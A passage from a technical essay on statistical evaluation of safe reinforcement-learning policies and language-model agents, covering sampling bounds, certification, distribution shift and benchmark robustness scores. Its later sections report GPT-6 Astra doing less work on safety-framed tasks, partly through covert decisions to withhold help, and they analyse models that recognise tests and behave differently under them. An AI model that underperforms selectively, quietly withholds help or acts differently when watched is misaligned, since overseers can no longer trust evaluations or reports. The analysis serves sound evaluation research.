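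Shrinkage is risky for safety decisions because it attributes part of a site's unusual result to noise. Suppose the five warehouses' costs of 12, 20, 24, 31 and 22 were measured averages. With 20 shifts each, D's cost would shrink from 31 to 30, still well over budget. With only two shifts each, the variance due to noise would be 50, more than the measured variance of 47.2. Cochran's subtraction would give zero, and every warehouse's estimate would shrink to the average of 21.8. D would appear to be within budget because the evaluator had collected too little data. Shrinkage is a reasonable way to estimate how much sites differ, but the company shouldn't use it to clear a site whose measured cost is over budget.

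### Dividing a fixed number of episodes

Suppose the company can run 1,000 test shifts in total, and the standard deviations are still 5 between sites and 10 between shifts. It can spread the shifts across many sites or concentrate them at a few.

| Sites | Shifts per site | Standard error of average return | Share of sites that could be worse than any tested | Margin of error at each site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
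| 1,000 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.3% | 40.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.59 | 3.0% | 11.0 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.77 | 5.8% | 7.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.61 | 25.9% | 2.8 |

The fourth column gives the tail bound at 95% confidence, assuming the results at each site are exact. The last column gives the corrected margin that holds at every tested site with 95% confidence.

Running one shift at each of 1,000 sites gives the best estimate of the average return, because every new site reduces both kinds of error. But one shift per site is too few to tell which sites exceed their budgets. If costs vary as much as returns, even 20 shifts per site leave a margin of error larger than D's excess of 6. A sensible compromise is a two-stage test, in which the company runs a few shifts at many sites, then many new ones at the sites that look worst.

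Setting up at a new site also costs money. If setup costs as much as running s shifts, the best number of shifts per site for estimating the average is (σ/ω)√s, whatever the total budget. When σ/ω = 2 and s = 25, this is 10 shifts.

### Aligned-PAC

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) develop a theory of the same two-level problem for AI systems in general. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, describes what developers want from a system as a distribution over specific requirements, each with a loss function, a distribution of examples and a threshold for acceptable loss. A self-driving car might have one requirement for imitating human drivers on ordinary roads and another for avoiding collisions in hazardous situations. A requirement corresponds to an environment, an example to an episode, the loss to the cost and the threshold to the budget.

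All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. Let r_t(h) be the expected loss of a fixed system h on requirement t, and let τ_t be the threshold. The system's risk is the average squared violation,

R(h) = E[ max(r_t(h) − τ_t, 0)² ],

and its mis-alignment gap is

G(h) = R(h) over all requirements − R(h) over the training requirements.

This gap resembles the held-out gap from the third view, except that slack on one requirement can't offset a violation of another. Like other gaps, it has to be interpreted alongside a level, here the risk on the training requirements.

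Their simplest method draws N new requirements and k examples for each, then does the same with requirements drawn from the training list. To estimate the gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε,

both rounded up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means 3,506 new requirements and 10 examples for each. Including the examples for the training requirements, the total is 70,120.

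The proof allows an error of ε/2 in each of the two risks, half from sampling only N requirements and half from bias due to having only k examples per requirement. Hoeffding's inequality keeps the sampling error below ε/4. Because the score is a squared violation, the bias is at most the variance of the average loss, which is at most 1/(4k), so setting k = 1/ε limits the bias to ε/4.

Sampling more requirements doesn't remove the bias. Suppose each loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the threshold is ½. The expected loss equals the threshold, so the true violation is zero. The average of k losses has a variance of 1/(4k), and by symmetry, averages above the threshold contribute half of it, so the expected measured squared violation is 1/(8k). At k = 10 this is 0.0125, however many such requirements the evaluator samples. The bias may not cancel when the evaluator subtracts one risk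 from the other, because expected losses may be close to the thresholds for new requirements but well below them for the training requirements.

The total number of examples in the simple method grows as 1/ε³. A multilevel estimator removes the extra factor of 1/ε:

1. At level 0, score many requirements using one example each.
2. At level j, draw a new requirement and 2^j examples. Score the average loss over all of them, then score each half separately, and record the full score minus the average of the two half scores.
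3. Average these corrections at each level and add them to the level 0 average.

Each correction estimates how much the bias changes when the number of examples doubles. In the coin-toss example, the level 0 score averages 1/8, and the next three corrections average −1/16, −1/32 and −1/64. The sum is 1/64, which equals the bias from using eight examples for every requirement. The method needs fewer examples overall because the two halves' errors mostly cancel in each correction. Corrections at higher levels therefore vary so little that a few are enough, and only those few need many examples. Some bias remains, but the evaluator can make it as small as necessary by adding levels.

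With the constants in the proof, the multilevel method needs fewer examples than the simple method only when ε is below about 0.0015, where either method needs some 20 billion. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it needs about 4 million examples, compared with 70,120 for the simple method. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua chose the constants to make the proof simple, and a tuned version would presumably need far fewer examples. They also prove that in the worst case any method needs a number of new requirements proportional to 1/ε², even if it learns the exact score of each one, so extra episodes can't replace extra environments.

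These theorems concern the average of squared violations, not the maximum. An average of 0.01 could mean that every requirement has a violation of 0.1, or that 1% of them have the largest possible violation and the rest have none. Rescaling costs can also make a violation hard to detect. If costs can reach 500, D's excess of 6 becomes 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its square is 0.000144, which is too small to detect with an estimate accurate to within 0.1.

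A pass-or-fail test in the same paper is closer to what the warehouse company needs. The evaluator approves the system only if its average loss is within the threshold for every sampled requirement. Showing with 95% confidence that at most 5% of requirements have violations above 0.1 takes 120 requirements with 35 examples each, and no union bound. With 35 examples, the test catches a violation of that size at least half the time, so the evaluator can account for noise by roughly doubling the number of requirements, from 59 to 120, rather than measuring each one precisely. But good systems can easily fail. A system whose loss equals its threshold on just one sampled requirement may fail about half the time.

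### Certificates across perturbation settings

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) apply union bounds to policies that a vendor supplies without revealing how they work. They ran 10,000 episodes in each of many simulated settings, which varied in sensor noise, motor noise, delay, friction and other factors. An episode fails if the robot doesn't complete its task or if its total cost exceeds 100. They certify a policy in a setting if an exact binomial upper limit on its failure probability is at most 5%. Certification therefore limits the probability of a costly episode, not the expected cost. The upper limits hold simultaneously for all settings in a group with 90% confidence.

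If an evaluation counts only cost violations and ignores task failures, a noisy environment can look misleadingly safe. Without noise, one policy for a simulated ant exceeded the cost limit in 97.5% of episodes and failed its task in 15.6%. With moderate sensor noise, it never exceeded the cost limit but failed its task in 85.7% of episodes.

Large differences between settings are easy to detect with this many episodes. For a simulated car, a policy trained with a penalty on cost failed in 4.6% of episodes without perturbations and in 74% with moderate sensor noise. Near the 5% threshold, however, random variation decides many of the verdicts:

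| Setting for the car | Measured failure rate | Upper limit | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No perturbation | 4.60% | 5.10% | Fail |
| Moderate normal motor noise | 4.44% | 4.93% | Pass |
| Stronger normal motor noise | 4.35% | 4.84% | Pass |
| Moderate uniform motor noise | 4.90% | 5.42% | Fail |

These verdicts may reflect sampling error rather than show that one kind of motor noise makes the car safe enough to deploy. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, and separate runs without perturbations gave rates of 4.59% and 4.81%. In a group of nine settings with small adversarial perturbations, the measured rates ranged over 0.39 points and the policy passed in two settings. Noise alone would typically produce a range of about 0.6 points across nine identical settings, so the results provide no evidence that the policy is safer in those two.

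Without the union bound, the upper limit in the unperturbed setting would be about 4.9%, and the policy would pass. The correction is still necessary, but it covers only one group of settings at a time. The car went through seven groups, so the chance of at least one false limit could be as high as 70%.

Certifying a failure rate near the threshold takes many episodes. For a single setting, GS and colleagues calculate that 45 episodes are enough if none fail, but 538 are needed if 20 fail and 1,202 if 50 fail. In the group of nine, certifying a measured rate of 4.6% would take about 16,000 episodes. As with discards, the evaluator has to fix the number of episodes in advance.

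The bounds on average return are much less informative. The car's average return without perturbations was 23.35, but its lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality was −276.64, which implies that the calculation assumed returns could span a range of 20,000. The average cost was 28.88 with an upper bound of 43.88, which implies a range of 1,000. The developers had trained this policy to keep its expected cost within 25. Even with 10,000 episodes, the bound is too loose to show whether the expected cost exceeds that limit by a little or a lot.

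## What experiments show about gaps between testing and deployment

Running more episodes reduces noise and testing in more environments reduces sampling error, but neither helps if the robot is deployed in environments unlike those tested. Every guarantee based on a random sample assumes that deployment environments come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

Let p(e) be the probability of environment e in testing and q(e) its probability in deployment. The share of environments where the policy exceeds its budget is higher in deployment than in testing by

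Σ [q(e) − p(e)] V(π, e),

where V is the violation indicator from the third view. This difference is at most the total variation distance between p and q. Suppose a random sample of 59 warehouses all pass, so the company can be 95% confident that at most 5% of warehouses of this kind exceed the budget. If 10% of its future customers run cold stores, and the company drew its sample from a list without any, the share in deployment could be as high as 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. The 59 results contain no information about cold stores. To find out how much a policy's results change under such a shift, researchers have to measure them on both sides of it.

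### Early results

By 2019, researchers had shown that a policy could perform perfectly in its training environments and still fail dangerously in new ones. In small grid worlds, averaging several trained models and adding a classifier that blocked dangerous actions greatly reduced the number of catastrophes. Similar changes made little difference in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, but disagreement among the models helped predict a catastrophe a few steps ahead, which could give a person time to intervene. These results are failure rates in new environments, which equal the gap between training and deployment because the policies had no failures in training.

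In 2020, Mankowitz and colleagues studied how errors in a model affect a policy's ability to meet its constraints at test time, and they knew of no earlier work on the question. They ran fixed policies from a standard constrained algorithm in simulations of a cart with a pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot while changing the physics. In their main comparisons of algorithms, they varied one property at a time, such as the mass of the pole or the length of the walker's thigh.

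The paper reports the levels of return and "overshoot", which is the violation as defined here, for each perturbation. It concludes that meeting the constraint in the unperturbed simulator isn't enough, because small physical differences can raise the cost as well as lower the return. The comparisons of algorithms average over five training runs, so any one of the five policies could have a much larger overshoot than the average.

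### One patient in training, nine in testing

Diabetes treatment is a natural test of this kind because patients respond differently to the same food and insulin. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on simulated patients covering three types of diabetes and three age groups. The policy observes the patient's glucose readings and their trend, the insulin and carbohydrate still active in the body, the time and the meal schedule. It chooses an insulin dose and can recommend a meal. The policy earns reward for lowering the predicted clinical risk over the next two hours without unnecessary interventions, and the cost penalises dangerous glucose levels and trends.

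In each cohort, Kwon and colleagues trained policies on patient 1 and tested them on patients 2 to 10. Policies that had met their constraint in training frequently broke safety requirements on the new patients. They report that time in range, the share of time that glucose stays within healthy limits, fell by more than 10%, and that an index of clinical risk rose. Both are differences between averages, the first in performance and the second in safety.

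The drop is consistent with the sampling theory, because one patient is a tiny sample. Even for a policy fixed in advance, testing one random patient would only give 95% confidence that at most 95% of patients would do worse than that patient. If the nine patients are a random sample of their cohort, we can be equally confident that at most 28% of the cohort would do worse than the worst of the nine. The average over the nine doesn't give this bound, so the worst patient's result is worth reporting too.

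The tests also lengthened the episode from one day in training to seven in evaluation. A policy might do worse over a week even with the patient it trained on, for example because small errors accumulate. To separate this effect from that of changing patients, an evaluator also has to run the policy for seven days on patient 1.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a program that predicts the patient's glucose before each action and blocks actions that look dangerous. Its predictor combines learned functions with weights that it adjusts to each patient. The policy doesn't have to be retrained. The shield raised time in range by 13–14% with strong baseline algorithms, including PPO-Lag and CPO, and reduced clinical risk and glucose variability.

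Adding a shield changes the policy, so the evaluator has to test the two together. The shield may also fail to block a dangerous dose that the policy chose if no weighting of the learned functions can represent how a new patient's glucose behaves.

### Randomised simulators and real robots

Robotics developers usually prepare for unknown physics with domain randomisation. They draw many simulators from a distribution, varying friction, mass and other properties, and train the policy to keep its average cost across them within the budget. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why the real cost can still exceed the budget. Averaging lets low-cost simulators offset high-cost ones, as it did with the warehouses, and the real robot may differ from every simulator.

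They prove that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus an average of

γL/(1 − γ) × W₁.

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the next states that a simulator predicts and those that really occur, and L limits how quickly the expected future cost changes between nearby states. The factor comes from comparing a robot that follows the simulator for t steps and then reality with one that follows the simulator for t + 1 steps and then reality. Their dynamics differ in a single step, so their expected costs differ by at most γ^(t+1) L W₁. Summing this bound over all t gives the expression above.

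With γ = 0.99, L = 2 near misses per metre and simulators that misplace the robot by 5 millimetres per step, the extra term is 0.99. The company could then guarantee a real cost of at most 25 by holding the simulated average to 24. But if a robot can bump into things, there may be no finite L.

The gap between simulation and reality is unknown in advance, so SPiDR uses disagreement among simulators as a substitute. At each training step, several simulators predict the next state from the same state and action. SPiDR sums the variances of their predictions, multiplies the total by a weight λ and adds the result to the cost, so the policy learns to avoid situations where the simulators disagree. In one run of a four-legged robot, disagreement was highest around moments when the robot stumbled or flipped over.

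As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the budget with this penalty also meets it in reality, as long as the penalty is at least as large as the true error term. That condition is the weak point, because simulators can all make the same wrong prediction. If none of them models glass partitions, their predictions don't differ near glass, and the penalty, which is λ times their disagreement, is zero there however large λ is. As and colleagues note that disagreement works best as a measure when the real environment is close to the simulated ones.

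On two real robotic platforms, SPiDR's policies met their constraints without any training on the robot. They performed as well as or better than policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation, which often violates constraints in practice. SPiDR also met its constraints in several simulated benchmarks with severe mismatches between training and evaluation conditions. These results compare the constrained quantity, as measured in deployment, with its limit, which is the comparison a buyer needs. Two platforms are too few to estimate how often the method would fail on others.

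### Testing a new policy with the old policy's data

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, point out that a guarantee like SPiDR's belongs to the training procedure and doesn't certify a particular policy in a particular place. Their method, Dejavu, does so without trusting the simulator. It requires an old policy that already works safely in production. To decide whether a new policy can replace it, the method takes four steps:

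1. Record runs of the old policy, π, in production.
2. For each step of a run, calculate how much more or less likely the new policy, π′, would have been to choose the recorded actions so far. This weight is the product of the ratios π′(a|s)/π(a|s) up to that step.
3. Multiply each step's cost by its weight and add up the discounted results. Averaged over runs, the total estimates the new policy's expected cost in production.
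4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for this average and add the largest cost that could arise after the recordings end. Install the new policy if the sum is within the budget.

Suppose the old policy takes a short cut on 20% of trips and the new one would take it on 50%. The short cut causes an average of 0.4 near misses per trip, and the long way round causes none. Each short-cut trip gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the weighted average is 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 near misses per trip. This equals the new policy's true average of 0.5 × 0.4, although the new policy has never run in the building.

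Dejavu's confidence limit stays valid however often the evaluator checks it, whereas many of the tests in earlier sections require the evaluator to fix the number of episodes in advance. The limit is based on a hypothetical gambler who bets that the average of the results Y, each between 0 and 1, is below m. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a bet size λ before seeing each result, which then multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(m − Y). If the true average is m, the bets are fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The evaluator can therefore reject m once the capital reaches 1/α.

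If m and α are both 5% and the gambler makes the largest bet allowed, each result of zero multiplies the capital by 1/0.95. The capital passes 20 after 59 zero results in a row, the same number as in the basic tail bound. A single result of 1 would reduce the capital to zero permanently, so practical versions use smaller bets.

A company that keeps updating its robot needs a guarantee for the whole series of updates. Dejavu keeps the probability that any installed policy ever exceeds the budget below α. It first divides α among the tests in shares of α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, as in the schedule for repeated verification under the tail view. When a candidate policy passes its test, Dejavu adds that test's share to later tests, and when a candidate fails, it reuses the recorded data.

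The guarantee holds only if the first policy is safe and nobody trains or chooses a candidate using the data that will test it. The old policy must also sometimes take the actions that the new one tends to take, because otherwise the recordings don't show what those actions lead to. Even then, the weights can become very large. If the new policy were 2.5 times as likely to choose the recorded action at each of ten steps, the weight would be about 9,500.

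Tangri and Calliess therefore cap the weights and train candidates to stay close to the old policy. If the cap takes effect, the estimated cost is too low, so a policy that violates the constraint can appear to satisfy it. The capped weights should average 1, so an average clearly below 1 is a sign that the cap is distorting the estimate.

Tests of Dejavu on three benchmarks with deliberately inaccurate simulators reportedly supported the theory. Dejavu outputs an upper limit on the expected cost in one production environment. A poor simulator can't make this limit wrong, but it can produce candidates that need far more production data to pass. Moving the shelves after the recordings could make the limit wrong.

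### Predicting which policy will do best

Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, note that training produces many saved policies with similar average rewards. When they trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid, the reward peaked at about the 3,000th iteration, dipped, and then fluctuated within a band until the 20,000th. Developers usually use trial and error on the robot to choose which policy from such a band to install.

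Khor and Weng propose ranking the policies by a worst-case estimate instead of the simulator's average. Let q(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in state s in the simulator, and ψ(s) the reward there. Their estimate is the lowest average of ψ over all distributions ρ that satisfy

Σ ρ(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k.

If no state has a reward more than 1/√k standard deviations above the mean, the solution is the mean minus √k times the standard deviation. The ranking therefore favours policies whose reward varies little from state to state.

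The paper presents a theorem that this worst-case estimate is at least as likely as the simulator's average to rank two policies correctly, whatever the simulator's unknown errors. This can't be true in general. Suppose k = 0.25 and one policy's reward is 6 or 14 with equal probability, so its mean is 10 and its worst-case estimate is 8. A second policy's reward is 8 or 10 with equal probability, so its mean is 9 and its worst-case estimate is 8.5. If the simulator has no errors, the first policy is better, and only the simulator's average ranks it first.

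The proof relies on the claim that the worst-case distribution always has a smaller variance than the simulated one. For rare accidents the opposite is true, because raising the probability of an accident from 1% to 5% raises the variance from about 0.01 to 0.05.

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. Khor and Weng compared the predictions with laboratory tests of walking, with and without disturbances, and found the worst-case estimate more reliable than the simulator's average. That is plausible for policies from the end of training, since their averages are nearly tied and the steadier policy may well cope better with a real floor. But a ranking doesn't measure how well a policy will perform in deployment or how much that will differ from its performance in testing, and the top-ranked policy could still exceed the budget.

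A developer might instead choose an algorithm with a reputation for robustness. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 such algorithms with standard ones across 273 settings. Some settings disturb observations, actions, dynamics, rewards or costs. Others add delays or change the meaning of what the policy sees. The disturbances may be random, adversarial or changes to a physical parameter. For tasks with a budget, the benchmark keeps the cost signal when it applies a disturbance, so an evaluator can measure both return and cost in the same setting.

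The robust algorithms did better on average, but both groups deteriorated markedly as the disturbances grew. The kind of shift an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. A label such as "robust to changes in dynamics" is therefore weak evidence, much like "worst-case feasible", and a buyer should ask for results under the relevant disturbance. The overall comparison also averages over settings that the researchers selected, so it gives more weight to disturbances they included in more versions and doesn't estimate the result in any particular deployment.

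### Language-model agents under altered conditions

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a booking database. For evaluation, the model and its tools together count as the fixed policy, and a task in a particular software setting is the environment. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. They ran every task five times under normal conditions and then again under altered ones.

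Their measure of environment robustness is

R_env = min(Acc_pert / Acc₀, 1),

where Acc₀ is the share of tasks solved under normal conditions and Acc_pert the share solved after a change in format. A typical change renames the field "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and turns 14:00:00 into 2:00 PM. They calculate prompt robustness in the same way, using five rewordings of each task that imitate how real users type.

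For safety, another language model reads the record of each task and lists any rules the agent broke. S_comp is the share of tasks without a violation. S_harm is 1 minus the average severity over the tasks with one, counting the most severe violation in each task. The overall safety score is

1 − (1 − S_comp)(1 − S_harm).

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, averaged over the two benchmarks. Four of the 15 agents illustrate the range:

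| Accuracy | Environment robustness | Prompt robustness | Tasks without violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80.0% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50.3% | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 44.2% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 16.7% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Across all 15 agents, environment robustness (R_env) ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 and prompt robustness from 0.76 to 0.96. Most agents handled changed formats well, but rewording the request made more difference. The agent with the best combined robustness score had an accuracy of 50.3%. R_env is in effect a relative gap from a fixed reference, so, as with other gaps, readers need to see the accuracy alongside it.

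The robustness score can also hide changes in which tasks an agent solves. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, an agent solves tasks 1 to 80 under normal conditions, and tasks 1 to 60 and 81 to 100 after the environment changes. R_env is 1, although the agent now fails 20 tasks it used to solve.

Capping the ratio at 1 biases the score in the other direction, much as truncating violations at zero does. If the uncapped ratio has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the capped score averages 0.96.

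The changes were also mild. Rabanser and colleagues caution that these changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in practice and leave out, for example, database migrations and new versions of a tool. Differences between kinds of task can be much larger. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an accuracy of 62.8% on one benchmark and 79.5% on the other, while the model's combined robustness scores are 0.95 and 0.97. As with Warehouse E, such a difference in accuracy may come from harder tasks rather than a weakness specific to the agent.

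### Average and worst success

A ratio of averages can't show how well an agent performs under the worst wording of a request. Suppose two agents each attempt every task under five wordings, and both succeed in 80% of attempts. The first solves 80% of the tasks under every wording and the rest under none. The second solves every task under four wordings and fails under the fifth. If a task counts only when the agent solves it under all five wordings, the first agent scores 80% and the second scores 0%. A customer who can't control how people phrase their requests would much prefer the first.

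The worst-case figure can overstate the effect of rewording, because agents also fail at random. If an agent has a 95% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the wording, it succeeds on all five wordings only 77% of the time. Rewording causes none of this 18-point drop, since the agent would also have a 77% chance of succeeding on all five attempts at the original wording. The worst-case figure therefore has to be compared with the result of repeating the original wording the same number of times. Rabanser and colleagues' protocol includes both repeated runs and rewordings, and they found that even with the wording unchanged, agents succeeded at least once substantially more often than they succeeded every time.

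Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters, but averaging can also hide them within the safety score itself. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits minor violations, with a severity of 0.25, in 4% of tasks.

The severity weights are also lenient. The judging model's instructions define a severity of 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high", with exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula counts these cases as medium and gives them a weight of 0.5.

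The most recent models had markedly fewer violations, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. S_comp measures a level rather than a gap, but an evaluator could get a gap by calculating S_comp separately under normal and altered conditions and taking the difference. The difference would show whether an agent that still completes its tasks after a change in format also still follows the rules.

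### The same task in a different context

A much larger effect appeared when OpenAI changed only the apparent purpose of a task. In the company's November 2026 report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when a coding task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The two versions of each task had the same technical content and differed only in variable and function names, comments and documentation, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

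Astra completed 16% of items when the work was framed as capabilities research and 10% when it was framed as safety research. If each framing is an environment and the share of completed items is the return, the return gap is 6 percentage points, or almost 40% of the higher figure. Environments are usually hard to compare because their tasks may differ in difficulty, but the code was the same under both framings, so harder tasks can't explain this gap. An evaluator who had tested Astra only on capabilities research would have overestimated how much it would complete for safety researchers. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap.

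Open refusals explain little of the gap. IT之家 reports that the gap was still 5 points after OpenAI removed cases with open refusals, and 4.7 after it also removed cases where the model's written reasoning stated an intention to withhold help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every case in which the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. This links ethical doubt to the poor results but doesn't prove that it caused them, since removing cases based on what happened during the task can distort the comparison.

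In the report's records of staff use, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to reduce its help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety-related tasks and 0.11% of capabilities tasks. Both figures are far smaller than the gap in completed work, so an evaluator who relied on these explicit decisions would have missed most of the problem. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically underperforming and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

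### When a policy responds to signs of a test

A policy can respond to cues such as names and comments in code. It can also respond to signs that a run is a test, which cause a worse problem for measurement because they appear in tests but not in deployment.

Suppose a policy treats a run as a test with probability t when it is one, and with probability f when it is ordinary use. Let a be its failure rate when it treats the run as a test and b its failure rate otherwise. Then

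failure rate in testing = ta + (1 − t)b,

failure rate in deployment = fa + (1 − f)b,

and the second exceeds the first by (t − f)(b − a). If the policy recognises 90% of tests, mistakes 10% of ordinary runs for tests, and has failure rates of 1% and 20%, the evaluator measures 2.9% and the users get 18.1%.

Running more tests only makes the evaluator more certain of the 2.9%. Choosing test sites at random from the company's customers wouldn't solve the problem, because a site during a test and the same site on an ordinary day are different environments. If every test has the cue and no ordinary day does, the two distributions don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. The bound at the start of this section then allows any failure rate in deployment. Weighting the results can't help either, since no test took place without the cue.

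A policy can behave differently during testing without anyone intending it. If inspectors wear orange vests and a robot learned in training to slow down near orange vests, it will have fewer near misses during inspections. Software tests can also contain cues. When Princeton University researchers checked their GAIA setup, they found that the paths of attached files contained the benchmark's name. Agents could also look up the answers on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark, so a high score might reflect access to published answers, which real tasks don't offer. The researchers have since removed the name from the paths and blocked common sites with copies.

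The strongest models appear to be recognizing tests more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. References to being tested had already appeared much more often in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to the news site Transformer, this led the independent evaluator Apollo Research to conclude that its own tests of GPT-6 Astra were of limited use.

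Evidence is mixed on whether a policy behaves better when it recognises a test (b greater than a), as many people assume. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so the tests understated how well they behaved.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. This version refused dangerous requests from ordinary users as reliably as the normal one. But the researchers could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and showing it the grader.

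An evaluator therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one. The tests may still rank models correctly, since models with better test results in OpenAI's study also tended to do better in production. That helps a company choose between two agents, but it doesn't show that the better one is within its budget.

Under the formula, developers could reduce the error by making tests harder to tell from ordinary use, which brings t closer to f, or by training policies to act the same way in both, which brings a closer to b. OpenAI warns that making tests realistic becomes harder as models improve, because an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The company also monitors its models in production, where it can observe deployment behaviour directly, but any harm it finds there has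 already happened.

In principle, Dejavu's calculation avoids both problems. It uses the new policy's action probabilities in situations the old policy encountered during ordinary use, so the observations contain no sign of a test, and the new policy doesn't act until it has passed. This could work for a warehouse robot that makes a few decisions per trip, but the weights grow too quickly for an agent that writes long texts. If the new policy were only 1% more likely than the old one to choose each of 1,000 recorded words, the weight would be about 21,000.
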